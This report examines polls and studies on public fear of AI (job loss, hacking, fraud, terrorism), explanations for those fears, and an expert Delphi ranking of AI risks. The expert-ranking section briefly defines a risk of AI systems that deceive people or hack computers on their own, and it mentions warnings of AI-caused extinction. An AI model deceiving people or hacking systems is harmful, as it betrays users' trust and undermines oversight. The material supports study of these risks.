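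Thinking further ahead about the country doesn't explain why people answer differently for the country and for themselves, because Fox News asked about the same five years in both questions. Retired people don't explain it either. They have no job to lose and are counted only in the figure for the country, but employed people in Quinnipiac's poll were just as likely as everyone else to expect fewer opportunities.

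Both answers can also be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. The two questions also measure different things, a prediction and a feeling. Someone may think it quite possible that their job will disappear but not worry, because they are about to retire or could easily find another.

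Wishful thinking may still play a part. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher labour market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. King's found a similar pattern in its survey, where 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own.

A pollster could test for wishful thinking by asking workers what share of all jobs AI will eliminate in the next five years and how likely their own job is to be among them. If workers are generally realistic about their own prospects, the average answers to the two questions should be about the same. None of these polls included these questions.

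The gap is narrower for some groups. King's found that 45% of British workers with degrees worried about their own jobs, compared with 34% of those without. Even so, six in ten employed American voters in the Fox News poll said learning to use AI was not important to their careers.

### Hacking and fraud

The largest figures are for cyberattacks. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The survey asked, "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", and 85% were concerned about "Cyberattacks with AI", one of the issues listed.

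The answer options probably raised that figure. People could say they were extremely concerned (32%), very concerned (26%), somewhat concerned (27%) or not at all concerned (9%), or that they were unfamiliar with the topic (6%). There was no option such as "not very concerned", so someone slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". The share who were extremely or very concerned, 58%, is a better measure of strong worry. The sample is also mixed, because Verasight recruited some of its panel at random by post and text message and some through targeted online advertising.

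When Quinnipiac asked about AI in general in March 2026, it offered a balanced set of answers, two concerned and two unconcerned, and 80% of respondents still said they were very or somewhat concerned.

In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within the next two decades, and 43% thought it very likely (Vigers and Lall). Such an attack could be a cyberattack or a military one, and the question covered a long period. Because the question was about governments, the result is little evidence of how many people fear criminals using AI.

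The same people were divided on whether AI would make national security risks worse (41%) or better (37%). This is consistent with the 87% if people expect AI to help the country's defenders as well as its enemies. Someone can be sure that foreign governments will use AI and still expect the total danger to stay the same or fall, so the 87% doesn't measure how many people expect more attacks.

Polls on AI scams are scarcer, although scams are probably the AI crime that ordinary people are most likely to encounter. An anonymous blog post, *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), reports a JL Partners survey of more than 3,000 people, carried out between December 2025 and February 2026. Falling for an AI-enabled fraud was the most common worry, with 37% putting it among their top three concerns about AI, compared with 18% for political bias in AI. The post is a weak source, and its 37% figure is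 not comparable with Verasight's because people could choose only three worries from a list, so a low share can mean that they were more worried about something else.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 28% of adults said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it, an experience that might make people feel exposed to fakes. Still, 56% were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real recording from an AI fake, while 42% were not. The poll didn't ask whether they would be as confident about a phone call from a cloned voice.

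### Terrorism and misuse

None of the surveys described here included a question about whether chatbots will help terrorists, and the studies of social media posts did not cover this either. The number of people who have this fear is therefore unknown. The closest survey questions are about terrorism without AI, or about misuse of AI in general.

In August 2026, Gallup asked 1,200 adults how worried they were "that you or someone in your family will become a victim of terrorism". Eleven percent were very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 33% not too worried and 29% not worried at all. The combined share who were very or somewhat worried was 37%, compared with 36% in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. That one-point difference is well within the four-point margin of error.

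Worry about terrorism rises and falls mainly with attacks. The share of people worried about their own family's safety was 24% in April 2000, 59% in early October 2001 and 51% in December 2015, days after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Chatbots have not produced a comparable rise, but some people may still believe that chatbots will help terrorists while thinking their own family is safe.

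Older people worry more about terrorism. 43% of people aged 55 and over were very or somewhat worried, compared with 29% of those aged 18 to 34. Younger people worry more about losing a job to technology, so the people who worry about AI and jobs are often not the ones who worry about attacks.

When the Fox News poll asked voters about the country, 73% were extremely or very concerned about attacks by Islamic terrorists and 70% about attacks by others. As with jobs, about twice as many people fear harm to the country as fear harm to themselves, although the two pollsters used different answer scales.

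The best figure on misuse in general comes from the September edition of Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollsters asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

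Most people, then, see human users of AI as the main danger. They may have been thinking of terrorists with chatbots, hostile governments, companies or scammers. The phrase "harm to humanity" suggests something larger than a single bombing. Respondents chose which danger seemed worse, so someone barely worried about either could still pick one. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many of those who chose misuse must also worry about AI itself.

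### When concern rose

General unease about AI grew suddenly. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Unease also grew in the AI Monitor, a yearly international survey by the research company Ipsos (2026). People in every country were more nervous about AI products than five years earlier, and almost all of the rise came in the first year, as ChatGPT spread.

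Pew's overall figure has been flat since 2023, but some age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among Americans under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Job fears grew sharply between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's overall figure stayed almost level.

Other pollsters did find a rise in general concern. In Fox News polls, 56% of voters said they were concerned about AI in 2023, 63% in December 2025 and 66% in March 2026. Pew's three-way question may miss this kind of change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become more worried without changing their answer.

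### Where AI ranks among other worries

People who say they are concerned about AI may be much more concerned about other things, such as the rent. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but more were that concerned about inflation (86%), healthcare (81%), gas prices and political divisions (both 80%), unemployment (73%), terrorism, the ability to pay bills (70%) and gun violence (69%). The prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb tied with AI.

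Chapman University in California seems to give AI a much higher rank. It has surveyed Americans' fears almost every year since 2014, and ranks each by the share of people who say they are afraid or very afraid of it. In April 2026 it surveyed 1,221 adults from a random online panel supplied by the polling company SSRS. According to the Japanese website Karapaia, in *Top 10 Things Americans Fear* (2026), AI harming politics came third (51.9%), behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and another world war (58%), and AI harming the economy came seventh (49.7%).

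Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, concluded that people feared AI more than a loved one's serious illness. But the illness scored 51.8%, only a tenth of a percentage point lower, or about one person in the sample. The survey's usual margin of error is between 3.5 and 4 points, according to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025). Fear of AI's effect on the economy scored two points lower than fear of the illness, so the order also depends on which question about AI is used.

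The rise of AI in the list also has little to do with growing fear. According to the Turkish article *AI Anxiety Enters Americans' Greatest Fears for the First Time* (Ayhan, 2026), 2026 was the first year in which the researchers asked separately about different harms from AI. AI's effect on politics therefore could not have appeared in an earlier top ten.

Most other fears also became less common, which moved AI up the ranking. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) puts fear of corrupt officials at 69.1% and fear of a loved one's serious illness at 58.9%. In 2026, they fell to 61.1% and 51.8%. The tenth most common fear in 2025 was at 52.7%, so fear of AI's effect on politics would have missed that year's top ten with its 2026 score.

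The share of people afraid of a terrorist attack fell from 49.9% in 2025 to 47.3% in 2026, yet this fear moved into the top ten, in tenth place. Fear of biological warfare entered in ninth place, although its share fell from 52.3% to 48.2%. A headline about either fear "entering the top ten" would wrongly suggest that it had become more common.

Cyberterrorism ranked fourth in 2025 at 55.9% but dropped out of the top ten in 2026, so it scored at most 47.3%, a fall too large to be chance. Americans' fear of cyberattacks in general seems to have declined in a year when AI was constantly in the news. The results for fear of AI replacing workers also differ from those of the other polls. That fear scored 49.2% in 2025, and in 2026 it ranked between 11th and 25th, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). The drop could be chance, but Chapman's results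 don't support the sharp rise in job fears that Quinnipiac measured. Perhaps more people now expect job losses without being more afraid of them.

In Chapman's data, people who use AI fear it less. Among those who use it at least once a week, 46% feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never use it. The researchers couldn't tell whether using AI reduces fear or whether less fearful people are more willing to use it.

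### Rich and developing countries

Outside the United States, AI also ranks high when people choose their concerns from a list. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research company Public First. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. Other leading worries included inflation, war and climate change. The most common concerns about AI included job losses, humans losing control of advanced AI and misuse by "bad actors", which is some evidence that fear of misuse is international.

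People in richer countries were generally the most pessimistic about AI. The balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Optimists in those countries often expected AI to bring economic growth and new opportunities.

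Ipsos found a similar contrast when it asked in 2026 whether products and services that use AI make people excited or nervous.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

The two answers add up to more than 100% in Asia-Pacific and Latin America because people could give both. About half of the people in Asia-Pacific were nervous, slightly more than in Europe, so the main difference between these two regions is that people in Asia-Pacific were much more excited. Asia-Pacific includes Japan and Australia, so the regions do not divide exactly into rich and poor.

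Other international surveys have found similar results. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of respondents in emerging economies believed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and they were more likely than those in advanced economies to report benefits already. Online polls in poorer countries tend to reach people who are wealthier, more urban and better educated than average, so they may exaggerate the optimism there.

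Wealth doesn't explain all the differences between countries' views of AI. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared nine rich countries and found more negative views in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States than in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Majorities in most of the nine countries expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

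People who are optimistic about AI's effect on society may also have particular fears that most of these international questions would not detect. A Nigerian who expects AI to help the economy, for example, may still be afraid of a scammer with a cloned voice. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that more people were concerned than excited about AI, so hopeful countries are the exception when a question asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other.

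## Why do these fears spread?

People may fear AI because of frightening headlines, warnings from AI companies' own leaders, or the experience of watching a chatbot do part of their job. Older ideas from sociology and psychology are that societies panic about each new technology in turn, and that people overrate dangers that are dreadful, new or easy to picture. These explanations lead to different predictions, so surveys and experiments can partly tell them apart. The evidence is best on the fear of losing a job, because researchers have studied it far more than fears of hacking and terrorism.

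### News coverage

In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) used topic modelling and language models to look for fear in nearly 70,000 news headlines about AI. They repeatedly found fearful language, including descriptions of AI as a threat to human existence, and concluded that such coverage "profoundly shapes public perception". Their data can't establish that, because they analysed headlines and not readers. Editors may choose alarming headlines because their readers are already worried.

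Newspapers also differ in which dangers they cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. The two most relevant here are "socioeconomic and environmental", which covers inequality and economic harm, and "malicious actors and misuse", which covers cyberattacks, disinformation and manipulation. An article could fall into both.

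| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Coverage of economic harm partly matches public opinion. Indians are among the most hopeful about AI, and Indian outlets wrote less about economic harm than American and British ones. But the comparison covers only six countries, so the match could easily be a coincidence, and journalists may be writing about what already troubles their readers.

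The misuse figures are weak evidence of how often news outlets covered criminal uses of AI. In right-leaning American outlets, 43.1% of the articles mentioned misuse, but many of the examples concerned attempts to make AI "woke" or to censor conservatives. Left-leaning outlets worried about far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud, and very few of their articles mentioned chatbots advising terrorists on biological weapons. Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they found, because many were missing or behind paywalls, so they may have missed some coverage of terrorism in subscription newspapers.

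YouTube videos about AI were not especially alarming before ChatGPT either. *Rage against the machine?* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024) studied videos from 2018 and found that most balanced threats against benefits or presented no threat.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, came closer to testing whether news changes minds. They surveyed the same Dutch adults several times during 2023 and analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the newspapers and news sites those people read. For each person they calculated a score for the tone of the coverage that person had probably seen:

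exposure = Σ (days per week the person reads an outlet) × (its number of ChatGPT articles) × (their average tone)

The sum covers all the outlets, and tone ranges from −1 (every sentence about ChatGPT is negative) to 1 (every sentence is positive). If someone reads one paper five days a week that has run 10 articles with an average tone of −0.2, and another twice a week that has run 20 articles with an average tone of 0.1, the first paper adds 5 × 10 × −0.2 = −10 to the score and the second adds 2 × 20 × 0.1 = 4. The total is −6, so this reader has seen mildly negative coverage.

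People who saw more coverage were quicker to hear of ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the predicted chance of learning about it by the next survey was 54% for people with high exposure and 45% for those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse.

Newspapers may therefore make people aware of a technology without shaping their opinion of it. The result covers only one country over ten months, and the surveys on ChatGPT began in January 2023, after the first wave of publicity, so they would have missed any rise in fear caused by the earliest stories.

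### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced the idea of moral panics in a 1972 book about British reactions to two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, people come to see a group or event as a threat to society's values, and newspapers simplify and stereotype it. Politicians, clergy and editors speak up for morality, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Society then finds ways to cope, and the panic fades or leaves new laws behind. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

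Later sociologists listed five marks of a moral panic, which Dubèl and colleagues summarise as growing concern, hostility towards a supposed culprit, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration, and a sudden eruption. Fear of AI has some of these. Concern has grown since 2022, and many people resent AI companies. Suddenness fits less well, because the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped in 2023 and then stayed level for three years. Exaggeration is the hardest to judge because it depends on how much harm AI does, and calling the fear a moral panic assumes that the harm is small.

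In the Netherlands, Dubèl and colleagues found no panic about ChatGPT. News coverage of it rose and then fell during 2023, its tone stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences declined. The people they surveyed came to expect a smaller and slightly better effect on society.

In *Will Chat GPT take our jobs?*, Sobiech-Buzała reached a similar conclusion about Poland after studying press articles and tweets from 2023. Writers often discussed job losses, and some Twitter users were pleased when the chatbot failed at something. But they rarely exaggerated or named a villain, and she described their mood as moderate unease with reasonable grounds. Her collection of tweets was tiny, with the word for "work" appearing only 10 times, so it could not have shown much panic even if there had been some.

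The study closest to fear of crime is *The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026). It collected 229 comments on a YouTube video called "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?", excluded 56 that were only emojis, requests or remarks about the channel, and sorted the other 173 into five stages of a panic.

- Threat: 30 comments described AI as dangerous.
- Folk devil: 45 comments named someone or something to blame. In 33 comments it was programmers, designers, users or technology companies.
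- Concern and solutions: the summary gives no totals for these two stages, but 16 comments proposed restricting AI.
- Subsidence: 50 comments played the danger down, 28 of them with jokes and only 3 with reasoned arguments.

According to the summary, 29% of the comments treated AI as a threat, but 30 of the 173 comments did, which is 17%. The 50 comments that played down the danger make up 29%, so the percentage may belong to that category instead.

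By these counts, more people dismissed the danger than described it. The jokes don't prove that people were calm, since people also joke about things that scare them. The video was about AI itself committing crimes, which is a different worry from criminals using chatbots, and its viewers may not represent the public.

### Earlier alarms about technology

The psychologist Amy Orben has described technology panics as a cycle, which Dubèl and colleagues outline. People blame a new technology for a worrying change in society. Politicians respond by funding research, and researchers start from scratch instead of building on studies of earlier technologies. Before they reach an answer, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

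In 1929 people feared that radio would replace conversation. Others later blamed online chat for ruining young people's language, and in the 2000s people panicked about the social network Myspace. The fear of machines taking jobs is also older than chatbots. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread".

The cycle explains why some alarm was likely whatever chatbots turned out to do. It also predicts that alarm will fade as the technology becomes familiar, but the evidence on that is mixed. Dai and colleagues found that predictions about AI became much rarer on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. But in American polls, fear for jobs rose in ChatGPT's third and fourth years, when hundreds of millions of people were used to it.

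Earlier false alarms are only a weak reason to doubt a new one. Radio couldn't write a letter or a computer program, so its history is a poor guide to the effects of machines that can. Some past fears were also partly right. Automatic exchanges, for example, eliminated many telephone switchboard jobs.

### Dread, novelty and vivid examples

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of dozens of activities and technologies, and found two qualities that the frightening ones tended to share. The first was dread, which people felt about hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and not chosen by their victims. The second was unfamiliarity. Hazards were more frightening when they were new, invisible or poorly understood. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that members of an American women's civic group and a group of students both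 ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items. Experts, whose rankings followed the number of deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

Slovic's group also asked people to estimate how many Americans died of various causes. People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

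A terrorist growing a deadly germ with a chatbot's help would score very high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while phone fraud would score low because it is familiar and rarely kills anyone. Slovic's findings therefore suggest that people would react more strongly to the idea of AI-assisted terrorism than to AI scams or job losses.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 campaign messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs were the most compelling, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mostly on the oldest people and on Trump voters, and messages about human extinction were the least compelling.

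Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember and engage with things that bear on one's own life. People may also avoid thinking about their own deaths. The researchers want the public to demand regulation, so they were looking for messages that would make people act. Someone can believe that a biological weapons attack is likely and still not be persuaded to sign a petition by a message about it. The test is therefore evidence against dread as a motive for action, but it doesn't show which danger people consider most likely.

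Vivid examples seem to matter. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then climbed in August 2025 after news stories about young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths were easy to imagine, especially for parents.

### Warnings from inside the industry

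In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the warning reached more than 100 million accounts on X. A similar warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023 had much less effect. Fortune attributes the difference to the public mood, since people were still astonished by ChatGPT in 2023, while by 2026 many were already angry about AI and its data centres. If so, existing fear of AI helped the warning spread at least as much as the warning added to that fear.

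Polls taken that month suggest that politics affects whether people find warnings about AI persuasive. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard three years of warnings from the same executives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split in a poll from 18 to 21 September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. This may be because people have come to associate AI with one party or with particular billionaires.

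Experiments on warnings have given different results. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Those who read the earlier dates were only slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, and they didn't change their views on when job losses would happen. As ScienceBlog notes, Menon and Zhang did not test whether the source of the forecast matters. Reading a sentence in a survey is also much less exposure than hearing months of interviews with a famous executive.

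More intensive exposure to warnings about AI produced a larger shift in opinion at a Harvard event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the general public. The researchers asked again only at the end of the event, so the effect may have worn off within days.

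Many critics think AI companies' warnings are advertising. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that companies seeking enormous investments need their technology to sound enormously powerful, and that saying it could end civilisation does this better than anything else. He accepts that the danger may still be real. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that talk of extinction distracts people from damage AI is already doing. Rival companies make the accusation too. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, the head of OpenAI made it about Anthropic's description of a model that could get past sophisticated cybersecurity. This case bears most directly on the fear of hacking, because governments raised alarms after Anthropic's announcement.

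Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Researchers with no stake in the companies are also worried, and several employees gave up valuable shares when they resigned to speak out. Alexander counts Hinton among the independent researchers, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

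This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but their warnings could also help them raise money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that the message appeals to investors and business customers but frightens consumers. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) similarly writes that airlines learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertisements because it made people think of crashes. Amodei disagrees that leaders' warnings gave AI a bad name. He blames the industry for not yet delivering benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases.

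The motive behind a warning matters less than its effect in explaining public fear, because cynical and honest warnings sound the same to people reading the news.

### Using AI at work

There is mixed evidence that people fear AI mainly because it is unfamiliar. Chapman University found that regular users were less afraid of AI's effect on politics than people who never used it. However, regular users were more afraid of its effect on jobs.

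Makridis used four waves of Gallup surveys of American workers between 2023 and early 2026 in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. In most waves, only 3% to 4% of workers thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. That share was usually more than twice as high among people who used AI at least several times a week as among those who used it a few times a month or year.

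In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The average estimate was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while less fearful workers were more likely to use it for writing.

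Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from experience. Someone who gets help with a draft sees AI as a useful assistant, while a programmer who watches it write working code sees it do the central part of the job. Workers whose jobs AI could do are also more likely to use it, which might explain the whole pattern, so the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds in the same broad occupational group. The link remained but was modest. Ten extra hours of use a week went with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, and the median user uses AI for only five hours a week.

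Managers can weaken the link between use and fear. Makridis found that the gap in fear between frequent and infrequent users was 11.1 points smaller among workers who strongly felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. The result held when he followed the same workers over time, so it can't be due simply to cheerful people working for good employers.

Evidence on whether seeing layoffs raises fear is weaker. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, so fear in those occupations can't simply be a response to colleagues losing their jobs. But workers do hear about layoffs elsewhere, and since 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and other large companies have cited AI as a reason for cuts. No comparable study has followed scam victims to see whether they became more afraid of AI.

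### Jobs, hacking and terrorism compared

Experience with AI at work explains who fears for their job better than it explains why the fear grew. Surveys by Hartley and colleagues found that the share of American workers using AI at work levelled off in the second half of 2025, but workers in Quinnipiac's polls grew more worried about their own jobs between 2025 and 2026. A rise in the number of users therefore can't explain the increase in worry. Over that year, the tools became more capable, companies began to blame AI for layoffs, and Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office jobs. Any of these could have contributed, but the polls can't separate their effects. A moral panic is a poor explanation, because the most worried workers tend to be those who know the tools best.

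Fear of hacking and fraud probably comes more from easily remembered examples. Most people have received a scam message, and many have been told that a company lost their data, so they can easily imagine a more convincing scam. Announcements about models that can break into computers may add to the fear. But researchers haven't directly tested any of these explanations for the fear of hacking, and the YouTube comments about crime are too few and too loosely related to serve as evidence.

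An attack with a chatbot-designed germ has every quality that Slovic found frightening, but there is little evidence that people fear chatbot-assisted terrorism. The subject barely appeared in the early social media studies or in the news that Allaham and colleagues collected. Americans' worry about terrorism has historically jumped after real attacks, and people may not dread chatbot-assisted attacks until one happens. If so, public fear could stay low for years and then rise within days of a single mass killing that the police traced to a chatbot's advice.

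## How do experts rank the same dangers?

Specialists in AI risk rank weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top, ahead of fraud and job losses. AI researchers in general worry much less than the public about jobs, but their views on criminal use are closer to the public's. The most detailed expert ranking has no separate category for terrorism, so it doesn't measure how worried experts are about terrorists using chatbots.

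### Three rounds of questions

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, which suits questions with little hard data. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's opinion from counting more than anyone else's, and the second round lets people who misread a question correct their answers.

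The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the ratings, their colleagues' comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. Some changed their minds, including one who revised a rating after deciding that races between AI companies could lead to severe harm. Another expert wrote, "I stand by my prior estimates." A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

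The 24 risks come from a list that condenses 1,725 risks described in 74 earlier frameworks. Three of them are closest to the public's fears:

- Weapons and cyberattacks: using AI to write malware, to develop weapons (including autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear ones) or to cause mass harm.
- Fraud and scams: using AI to cheat, blackmail or impersonate people. This entry also includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual images.
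- Inequality and unemployment: automated jobs, worse working conditions and wider inequality.

The first group would include an attack with a germ designed by a chatbot, an army's autonomous drones and a teenager's malware. A high rating for the group therefore doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind.

### The ratings

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. These were the levels for deaths and money:

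| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

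Expected severity is the average level, weighted by probability:

severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. The severity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.75 = 3.15, slightly worse than "substantial".

Experts rated each risk in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies do nothing new about AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take sensible and affordable precautions. In a separate question, everyone chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

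| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions | Picked as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 12% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |
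| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | 11% | Outside the top five |
| Fraud and scams | Outside the top five | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that can deceive people, hack computers or design weapons, whether or not a person tells them to. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe.

The panel rated the combined risk of weapons and cyberattacks joint first for severity and picked it most often as a top concern. Almost three-quarters of the experts left it off their lists of three, but it still appeared about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random.

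The panel estimated that weapons and cyberattacks had a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions, and a 12% chance with them. The estimate for inequality and unemployment with precautions was similar (11%), although this risk was outside the top five on both other measures. One expert explained that inequality is deeply rooted in economic systems, which a few safety measures would not change.

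The experts may have had little basis for estimating how much precautions would help. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions briefly, so people may have imagined very different policies. One expert wondered whether a drop of 5 to 10 points was just a convenient round number.

### Severity and concern

Experts rated severity only for subjects they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 93 in fraud and 66 in inequality and unemployment. But every expert could choose any risk as a top concern, including one they knew only from the news.

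Experts ranked relying too much on AI 8th among their top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may be especially prominent in their mind, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses. As an example of the second, one expert chose the loss of human control over decisions partly because other people were likely to neglect it, and the scale measures deaths and dollars, not neglect.

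A few different answers could also have changed the order of the severity ranking, because the five highest scores lie within 0.05 of each other on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues set a formal standard for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not on severity, for which they report averages. Experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

### What the panel meant by catastrophe

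A 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks means a 21% chance of at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. One expert appears to have treated the $100 billion as a five-year total, and argued that AI-assisted scams were already catastrophic because they cost more than $20 billion a year. A comment on cyberattacks applied the same threshold to the combined cost of every attack that involved AI.

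That comment is about the use of AI, not the harm that AI added. Another expert noticed this problem while rating a different risk and asked whether the study meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

The threshold also makes the estimate for jobs hard to interpret. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. That would count as a catastrophe even if the economy as a whole were doing well. The 11% chance for inequality and unemployment could therefore cover anything from a bad year for one profession to mass unemployment.

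The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or higher (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the risks are probably linked and the panel never estimated the combined chance. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

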